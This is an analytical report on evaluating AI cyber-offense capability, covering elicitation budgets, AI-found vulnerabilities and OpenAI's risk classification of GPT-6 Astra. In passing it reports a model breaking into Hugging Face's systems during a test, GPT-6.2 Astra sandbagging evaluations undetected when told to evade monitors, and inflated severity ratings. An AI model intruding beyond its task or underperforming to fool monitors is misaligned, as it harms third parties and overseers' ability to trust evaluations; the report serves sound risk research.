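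ExploitGym's two-hour limit affects some models much more than others. From the average times that Wang and colleagues report, it is possible to work out how long the unsuccessful runs lasted:

| Model | Average unsuccessful run |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 112 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 minutes |

Most of Mythos Preview's failed runs must have ended at or near the time limit, so some might have succeeded with more time. The same is true of GLM-5.1, although more time is less likely to have helped it because it solved so few tasks. Opus 4.7 usually stopped long before the limit, so a longer one would not have helped unless the testers also got it to continue. Wei and colleagues had removed the command that let their agent give up, to prevent this kind of early stopping.

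*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) tested a scaffold for GLM-5.3 on 40 of ExploitGym's flaws, and the complete system exploited 30. When the researchers removed parts one at a time, the count fell each time, to as low as 18. The complete system also used the fewest tokens and cost the least, so the improvement did not come from a larger budget.

The 75 percent success rate can't be compared with the full ExploitGym results, because the researchers chose the 40 flaws. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI they thought only 60 to 70 percent of the collection could be exploited, so the 40 may be easier to exploit than average.

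### How much the weaker tests missed

These experiments give rough false negative rates for the weaker test in each pair, if we treat the stronger test as correct. The last column assumes that the stronger test detected everything the weaker one did.

| Test and model | Weaker test | Stronger test | Share of successes that the weaker test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 100% | 95% |
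| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (below 30 million tokens, then up to 100 million) | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 40% | 92% | 57% |
| 40 ExploitGym flaws, GLM-5.3 | 45% | 75% | 40% |
| 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, Qwen2.5 | 58% | at least 81% | at least 28% |

The stronger tests probably missed some successes too, so the rates may be too low for these cases. But the rates are a poor guide to a typical evaluation, because researchers have more reason to publish a large improvement than a failed attempt to find one. Some of the weaker tests also forbade the model to reason or to run code, which hardly any evaluator would do today.

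Extra effort sometimes yields very little. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether models can find business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in an application's rules, such as who may see which records. Its main test allows 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. A follow-up with larger limits produced eight successes, but five came within the original limits. Seven tasks remained unsolved. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol took 238 turns and spent $13.18, partly on trying 10,000 identifiers one after another, but reached the time limit without proposing an answer or identifying the rule that the application failed to enforce.

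McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. A larger budget helps a model that is still making progress when its budget runs out, but not one that is searching in the wrong place.

### Why a small gain per step can matter so much

Extra elicitation effort usually affects the rate of complete attacks and partial scores by different amounts. Suppose better elicitation raised the success rate per step from 70 to 90 percent in the ten-step attack described earlier. If success at each step is independent of the others, the rate of complete attacks would rise from about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) to 35 percent (0.9¹⁰), making them about 12 times as common. The average share of steps completed would be only about 2.6 times as high.

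An improvement of that size doesn't require a much better model. If a model with a 70 percent chance at each step can notice a failure and retry that step once, its chance per step rises to 91 percent, and the whole attack succeeds 39 percent of the time. Restarting the whole attack helps much less. Two full runs would succeed at least once only 6 percent of the time, and it would take about 17 to match the single retry at each step. Debuggers and long runs may help so much with exploits partly because both let a model repair a mistake without losing earlier progress.

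The independence assumption is doubtful, because one missing tool can make several steps fail. In the extreme case, 70 percent of runs would have everything they needed and complete all ten steps, while the rest would complete none. Each step would still succeed in 70 percent of runs, but so would the whole attack. The steps may also differ in difficulty. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find a flaw, prove it and repair it. The models were good at repairs, but the first two stages limited their overall results.

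Results on AISI's range fit the simple model only loosely. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have taken over the network in about two of ten runs, but it never did. This could be bad luck, since under those assumptions there is a roughly 9 percent chance of no takeovers in ten runs, but it may also mean that some of the later steps are harder.

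Scores that a judge assigns to written answers respond differently to effort. HealthBench grades medical advice against rubrics written by doctors. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points. Allowing repeated answers and keeping the best one had a much larger effect, adding 14 percentage points to the share of runs that reached a fixed pass mark. But when the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

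Making repeated attempts is useful only if someone can recognise the best one. An attacker can run ten attempted exploits and keep the one that works, but may not know which of ten written plans is best. A best-of-ten rubric score can therefore overstate the help a real user would get, whereas an exploit that works on the tenth attempt is still usable. AISI also thinks extra compute helps most when the model can check its own work, which would explain why AISI's partial scores for The Last Ones rose with the budget while HealthBench scores barely changed.

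### Whose ability does the test measure?

If experts spend weeks helping a model, its success may be partly due to their work. In the extreme case, an expert could write nearly all of the exploit and have the model fill in the last line. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help for this reason, writing that external knowledge "muddies the water" about whether the model itself contributed to the risk.

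The type of help matters more than the amount. A hint about where a particular flaw lies does part of the task for the model, unlike a debugger or a general scaffold. Once somebody publishes such a tool, people who could never have built it can use it on any number of targets. Palisade's 500-hour agent took far more expert labour than most attackers could supply, but a criminal with a copy would not have to repeat that work.

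Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers worried about misuse need only match the attackers' elicitation effort. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes this approach, basing elicitation resources on what the relevant attackers could obtain.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, hacking challenges that human volunteers had attempted with the help of 2025 chatbots. The volunteers had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code solved them all, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung. The models were both newer and better equipped than the chatbots, so the study can't separate the effects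 of these two differences, but it shows that heavy expert help was unnecessary.

The same test would be much too weak to represent a government with skilled staff and a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets to indicate what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do. The right budget also changes over time, because criminals may be able to afford an attack that only a government can afford this year once the price of computing falls.

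## AI-found flaws and AI-built exploits in the real world

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, and it withheld the model from the public because of what attackers might do with it. By November, outsiders could test these claims by comparing the severity ratings with the judgments of the people who maintain the software, and by checking how many of the flaws attackers had used.

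### How severe the flaws were

Claude gave each flaw its first severity rating. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. The contractors chose the same severity as Claude in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent. If the remaining findings were as accurate, the model would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

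But the 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the human reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, and another copy of Mythos Preview screened out minor ones. The reviewers could therefore catch harmless bugs that Claude had rated critical, but would rarely see critical bugs it had rated low.

A larger check in May, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was less favourable. It covered 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, found that 165 were not real and another 493 were real but less serious than rated, so more than a third of the ratings were wrong.

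The maintainers' ratings were lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck looked at flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated.

| Reviewers | Flaws they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, April | 198 reports, chosen for severity | 89% received the same rating as Claude's |
| Mostly outside firms, May | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | 62.4% were real and high or critical |
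| Maintainers, September | Flaws with a rating from both | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

The samples are too different to show exactly how much Claude exaggerates. Maintainers usually rate a flaw by publishing a security advisory, so the September comparison leaves out most flaws that they dismissed or hadn't yet handled. Human assessors also often disagree with each other about severity, so some of the gap would probably exist even if Claude were as good as a human expert. Garrity complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS answers behind its ratings, which would show where the disagreements come from.

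Still, both later checks suggest that the 89 percent figure was too favourable. Anthropic acknowledged in October that some maintainers consider the ratings inflated, according to *Glasswing* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site that covers AI.

### Counting the fixes

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the share of findings that reviewers confirm, though patches take time to appear. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for open-source software on 2 November:

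| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The company's "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent means that 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed findings were confirmed. The reviewed findings are only a sixth of the candidates, and the confirmed ones include already-reported flaws and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate also excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. The 45 reports that curl received in November came from a service that lets maintainers check the findings themselves.

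VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, and calls the result a "staggering failure".

The figure of 217 comes from the status column of Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that hides most details until the maintainers have had time to respond. As KIberblick points out, the dashboard's count of 629 also includes patches that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, the ledger's count rose from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose from 421 to 629. The claim that fixes had nearly stopped therefore depends on using the ledger's count. Even by the dashboard's count, only about one reported flaw in eight had a patch.

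VulnCheck also took a rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. In September, Garrity had identified 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern.

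The fix count is low partly because too few people are available to review and patch the flaws. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

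Neither count includes fixes that Anthropic's partners make to their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than all the fixes in the ledger. In May, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but outsiders can't check most of these because the companies haven't published the details. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells the model and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

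### How often attackers used them

VulnCheck also compared AI-found flaws with its own list of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, which is longer than the US government's KEV catalog. For his July review, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined his record of Anthropic's disclosures with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws that these sources attributed to AI-assisted discovery, compared with 1.4 percent of all vulnerabilities. Garrity concluded that the data did not suggest AI-found flaws were inherently more likely to be exploited.

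The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 1.3 percent is the share of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that attackers had used so far. The 1.4 percent is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs in the same period. AI-found flaws are mostly recent, and the median time from a CVE's publication to its addition to the list was 80 days, so more of the 1,061 will probably be added. A fairer comparison would track AI-found and other flaws from the same months for the same length of time.

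Fourteen cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 1,061 flaws were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 percent. AI-found flaws might be anywhere from half to one and a half times as likely to be exploited as others.

In July, Garrity had matched 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and attackers had used one of them. By November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had used two of these, including a critical flaw in Ghost, a system for publishing websites. Two out of 442 is 0.45 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6 percent, so this doesn't show that attackers find Anthropic's discoveries less useful than other flaws.

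### More serious bugs, perhaps by choice

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found a larger difference between flaws that Google considered likely to be AI-discovered and other CVEs. In the first group, 50 percent allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on the machine from elsewhere. The figure for other CVEs was 26 percent, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

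AI-found flaws also had higher ratings on Google's own risk scale. Google rated 58 percent of them medium and 39 percent low, compared with 28 percent medium and 69 percent low for the rest. This leaves about 3 percent above medium in each group, so the AI-found flaws were no more likely to be in the highest categories.

Google thinks much of the difference comes from how researchers use AI. They tend to point it at critical infrastructure instead of scanning everything, and they hope to find serious flaws in important software. A similar difference might appear if human experts chose the same targets. Google also warned that public records miss many AI-discovered flaws. If finders mentioned AI only for impressive discoveries, AI-found flaws would look more serious than they are.

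VulnCheck's and Google's results are compatible. A flaw that lets attackers run code remotely is more useful to them, but they may still ignore it if few potential victims use the software or if everyone has already patched it. As the studies of CVSS found, a flaw can be severe even if attackers never exploit it.

### Why a model's bugs say little about its danger

Nearly all the AI-found flaws in these comparisons come from people who used AI to help defenders. They told the maintainers, who could often fix the flaw before anyone else knew about it. If a criminal used the same model to find a flaw, nobody would credit the AI in a CVE record. If the attack were discovered, the flaw would probably be counted among those that AI did not find.

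Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software. If its owner reports them all and the maintainers repair them quickly, attackers may later exploit ten against people who haven't updated. If a criminal group has the model instead, it might exploit only the best ten, but against victims who have no patch to install. The exploitation rate is 1 percent in both cases, even though the second case could do far more damage.

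The rate also doesn't measure AI's role in developing exploits. VulnCheck's 14 cases show that attackers exploited flaws that AI had discovered, but not that AI helped build the attacks. The BeyondTrust case is similar. A company called Hacktron AI used AI to discover a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. After the discovery became public, one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days, according to Mascellino, and five more groups did so within seven. They may have written their exploits with AI or by hand.

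In laboratory tests, models such as Mythos Preview are good at turning a published flaw or patch into an exploit. If attackers were using models this way, more known flaws should be exploited, and sooner. Google's figures fit this prediction. The average number of flaws newly exploited each month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, rose only from 8 to 11 a month, while flaws that were already known rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google suggested that AI tools might have contributed.

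Another possible explanation is that attackers had many more flaws to choose from, since the number published doubled between January and July. VulnCheck's data are also more mixed. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days, but attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck and Google clearly count different things, since VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, or more than 80 a month, compared with Google's 18.

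### A criminal exploit with an invented score

Exploits taken from attackers would be the most direct evidence of AI-built exploits outside the laboratory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

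Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and build the exploit, largely because of how the exploit was written. The code was tidy, like a textbook example, and full of explanatory comments, which criminals have little reason to write. One comment gave a CVSS severity score that the AI had made up.

The score was worthless as a measure of severity, but it was useful evidence that an AI had written the code. A person might copy a severity score from a database, but would have little reason to invent one for a flaw that wasn't in any database yet.

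These clues are stronger evidence that AI wrote the code than that AI found the flaw. A criminal could have found the flaw without AI and then asked a chatbot to write the program. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the tool's logic, a kind that conventional scanners tend to miss and AI models are good at spotting. Human researchers find such mistakes too, so this is weaker evidence than the invented score.

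Google did not think the criminals had used its Gemini model and did not name another, so the case can't show whether any model's test scores had predicted it. It does show that criminals could get useful help from AI while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. An attacker who removed the comments and reformatted the code would leave much less evidence of AI use, so the cases investigators recognise are likely to involve careless attackers.

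By September, Google had confirmed attacks on several flaws that AI had discovered, including the one in BeyondTrust's software. It called them an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

### Were the Mythos claims overstated?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and reached different conclusions about its two main skills. It found strong evidence of a jump in exploit development. On Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had seemed about equally capable partly because some tests were too easy to separate them. Sceptics relying on that apparent tie had pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe.

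The evidence on finding flaws was divided. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks.

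But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that much searching with an older model might have produced a similar rise. AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than discovering it, so this doesn't show that those models could have replaced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's single low-severity discovery in curl suggested that earlier tools had already found most of what it could find there.

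Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The maintainers' lower ratings, which became public three months later, cast some doubt on its judgement of severity. However, the model could exaggerate severity and still judge it better than its predecessors did.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was more critical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but Schneier is right that this prevents outsiders from checking its claims when they matter most.

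### Why the prediction is hard to test

Anthropic warned about what would happen if attackers had a model like Mythos Preview, then kept the model from most of them. The lack of a disaster in the following months is therefore weak evidence against the warning. Anthropic has since widened access, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company was still dividing users of its cyber models into three tiers in October. Attackers could also use other developers' models, so a rise in attacks would not by itself confirm the warning about Mythos Preview.

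Safeguards create a similar problem for models that the public can use. Testers often switch them off, but a criminal has to get past them or find another model. A low number of attacks could therefore mean either that the safeguards worked or that the tests overstated the danger.

A warning about a model, like a high severity score, can lead people to fix flaws, which can make the warning look exaggerated later. The criminal exploit that Google intercepted might have become the clearest example of AI-enabled harm in 2026, but it is recorded as an attempt with no known victims, possibly because Google stopped it in time.

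Some attacks probably succeed without anyone noticing. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers, called canaries, to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, the canaries detected attacks on 61 of the year's newly exploited flaws. Only 12 of those flaws were in the KEV catalog, so researchers who relied on it would have missed the other 49. The canaries can't detect attacks on software they don't run or attacks aimed at a single victim.

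Anthropic's ledger could allow a limited test. For each flaw, it contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets others check later that the company hasn't changed the details. Once the details are public, researchers could count how many flaws attackers had used after Anthropic listed them but before a patch was available. This would show how often attackers find the same flaws as the model, though not whether they used AI.

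The backlog gives attackers plenty of time. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that reporting the 23,000 candidates then known would take about 2.4 years at the early pace. Anthropic has since sped up, but by November it had almost 33,000 candidates it had not reported to maintainers. An unknown number of these are false alarms or duplicates.

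## How risk decisions weigh demonstrations and scores

Developers have to judge how dangerous a model is before they release it, because evidence from real attacks comes only once the model is in use. Many have published safety frameworks that define which capabilities they would treat as dangerous and what precautions they would take. These definitions mostly describe attacks on real systems, but tests before release produce exploits, scores and expert opinions, and someone has to decide whether that evidence meets the definition.

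### What the thresholds ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. The company has to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

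*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. The last column below gives the kind of evidence each definition seems to require. "Hardened" means strongly defended, and "uplift" means the extra help an attacker gets from the model.

| Developer | Definition | Evidence it calls for |
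|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", or automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Working exploits or complete attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in actual use, or complete attacks on hardened targets using novel strategies, in both cases without human guidance | Working exploits against many targets, or complete attacks |
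| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Demonstrations, or a judgement of how much the model helps |
| Google | "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expert judgement about likely harm |
| Meta | Finding and reliably exploiting flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Working exploits and an estimate of human effort |
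| Magic | Cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold | A comparison of costs with and without the model |

None of these definitions uses a benchmark score as its threshold. Another of Meta's thresholds comes closest, referring to solving complex hacking-contest challenges as well as a professional. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold. Jackson and colleagues found no authoritative set of government thresholds and considered the existing ones vague or high-level.

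Even a definition based on working exploits requires judgement. OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for exploits in "many" systems and at "all severity levels", so an evaluator with two or three successes still has to decide whether they are typical.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI strengthened its precautions for GPT-6 Astra before announcing any working exploit by the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company cited internal evaluations and expert assessments and said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

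The company had taken a similar approach to its lower threshold. In December 2025, it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI* (2025). The following February, it released the first model it "treated as" High.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. It compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, among others:

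| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code (at least one success in four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios (solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

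Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, with up to five attempts at each of the 41 flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model's memory of old vulnerabilities had inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

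OpenAI designed another set of tests to find out whether Astra could build zero-day exploits for hardened targets by itself. Experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

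OpenAI did not name any single result as decisive. The browser and operating-system exploits probably mattered most, because they match the definition of Critical much more closely than a high score on known flaws. But they covered only two targets, and the definition calls for "many". Irregular's tests were also less clear. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, perhaps because the two organisations tested different products or meant different things by "hardened". Either way, OpenAI had to generalise from a few successes.

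OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical when it released them in November, according to a company statement in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed this classification from "additional informational assessments".

AISI's Zero Energy results came out two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The range tested whether a model could carry out novel attacks on a hardened company network, which is close to the other half of OpenAI's Critical definition. The results therefore support the classification, although no security team was defending the network. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations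 to reassess their resilience immediately.

### Score lines in biology

OpenAI judged the same model, Astra, differently in biology, where a full demonstration could be dangerous. For the Critical level, it used four tests in which Astra had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, and set an "indicative threshold" for each. Astra fell short of all four thresholds. It scored 0.528 on a test with a threshold of 0.600, and its best score on another was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

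The thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI wrote that setting them was difficult for three of the four tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. How refusals are counted can also change a score considerably. In a test for the lower High level, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after an adjustment for questions it had refused to answer. Both scores were above the 36 percent threshold, but if the threshold had been 55 percent, the result would have depended on the adjustment.

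A low score can also have little to do with ability. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0 percent and the older Sol scored 7.6, while picking one protein at random would average 20. The model didn't know that only one answer was correct, so it may have rejected all five or chosen several. Some earlier versions of Astra had learned this from a label that the testers accidentally left in the environment. Neither Astra's zero nor a higher score from a version that had read the label would reliably measure knowledge of biology.

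### Safety cases and the burden of proof

OpenAI was also changing its approach to training. During ExploitGym, an internal cyber test, a model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI said its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

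In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, added safety cases to the company's own process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without internet access and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

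These measures leave the definition of a dangerous cyber capability unchanged, but they make it less important to know exactly when a model has crossed the threshold, because some controls apply before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The company has to show that continuing is safe. By December it wanted all leading developers to accept a similar duty at a series of shared capability thresholds, but it had not specified the thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

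### Three rules for one invented model

Suppose that a new model gets high marks for its attack plans but has not produced a working exploit. Its developer could follow one of three rules:

- Under a demonstration rule, the developer restricts a model only if it has built a working exploit. This model goes on general release.
- Under a score rule, the developer restricts any model whose score crosses a set line. This model stays restricted.
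- Under an inability rule, the developer restricts every model unless the tests show that it lacks the capability. This model stays restricted too, since its high score is evidence of ability.

The invented example of 1,000 models, half of which can write exploits for well-defended software, illustrates the errors each rule would cause. In that example, the rubric caught more of the capable models than the demonstration test did, but gave far more false alarms. In the table, a model that fails both tests counts as having shown inability, and the two tests' errors are assumed to be unrelated.

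| Rule | Capable models released without restrictions | Incapable models restricted needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 200 | 10 |
| Score | 75 | 200 |
| Inability | 30 | 206 |

The demonstration rule keeps models available to defenders but releases 200 dangerous ones. The inability rule releases only 30 dangerous models but restricts 206 harmless ones. The two rules give different results only for models with a high score and no exploit, like the invented one. Of these 366 models, 170 are capable and 196 are not. Restricting all of them is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one.

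The choice depends heavily on how common the capability is. If only one model in twenty had it, then among models with a high score and no exploit, 17 would be capable and 372 would not. The inability rule would be better only if releasing a dangerous model was at least about 22 times as harmful as a needless restriction. That may still be a reasonable assumption for a model that could help attack hospitals or power stations.

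The score rule does not produce the lowest losses in either version of the example. It does not count working exploits by models with low scores, even though a working exploit is rarely a false alarm. A developer that uses a score rule should therefore at least add an exception for working exploits.

For Astra, OpenAI used something close to all three rules. It increased security in August because it could not rule out the capability, used score thresholds in biology, and relied largely on exploits for the formal cyber classification. Different decisions can reasonably require different evidence. Extra monitoring inside a company is fairly cheap and easy to undo, so weak evidence can justify it. A long release delay costs much more, and publishing a model's weights can't be undone.

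The inability rule depends on tests that reliably show inability. OpenAI found that when testers told GPT-6.2 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. It was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hid anything in the real tests. But a developer that plans to clear a model because it fails tests has to consider the possibility. Mowshowitz raised the same worry about Astra's biology results, since the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. He doubted that it deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident that it didn't.

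### What the companies leave unstated

To choose sensibly between these rules, a developer has to decide how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one, but companies rarely state that judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from other high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Outsiders therefore have to infer a company's risk tolerance from what it does.

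Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best practice from each company would have scored 54 percent. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes testing, it would have scored only 39 percent, the lowest of the four areas reviewed. The reviewers graded written commitments and acknowledged that actual practice may differ, so a low score doesn't prove that a company tests badly. Frameworks have also changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with several outside testers, although Anthropic had the highest overall grade.

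Commitments on elicitation can be equally hard to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the features these policies share. Outsiders can assess whether a company has done this only if it publishes the tools, attempts and budgets behind its results. OpenAI published some of this for Astra's browser and operating-system tests, including the number of assistants and the hours. Those tests succeeded, but the case for full disclosure is much stronger when a company reports a failure and wants to treat it as evidence of safety.

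The wording of the frameworks also gives companies a lot of freedom. The reviewers found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important steps, including pauses in development, and often couldn't tell who had the final say. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complained that OpenAI's framework didn't specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and so wasn't much of a commitment. This matters more now that some of these documents have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but vague commitments are harder to violate, and the reviewers considered it legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to address such laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

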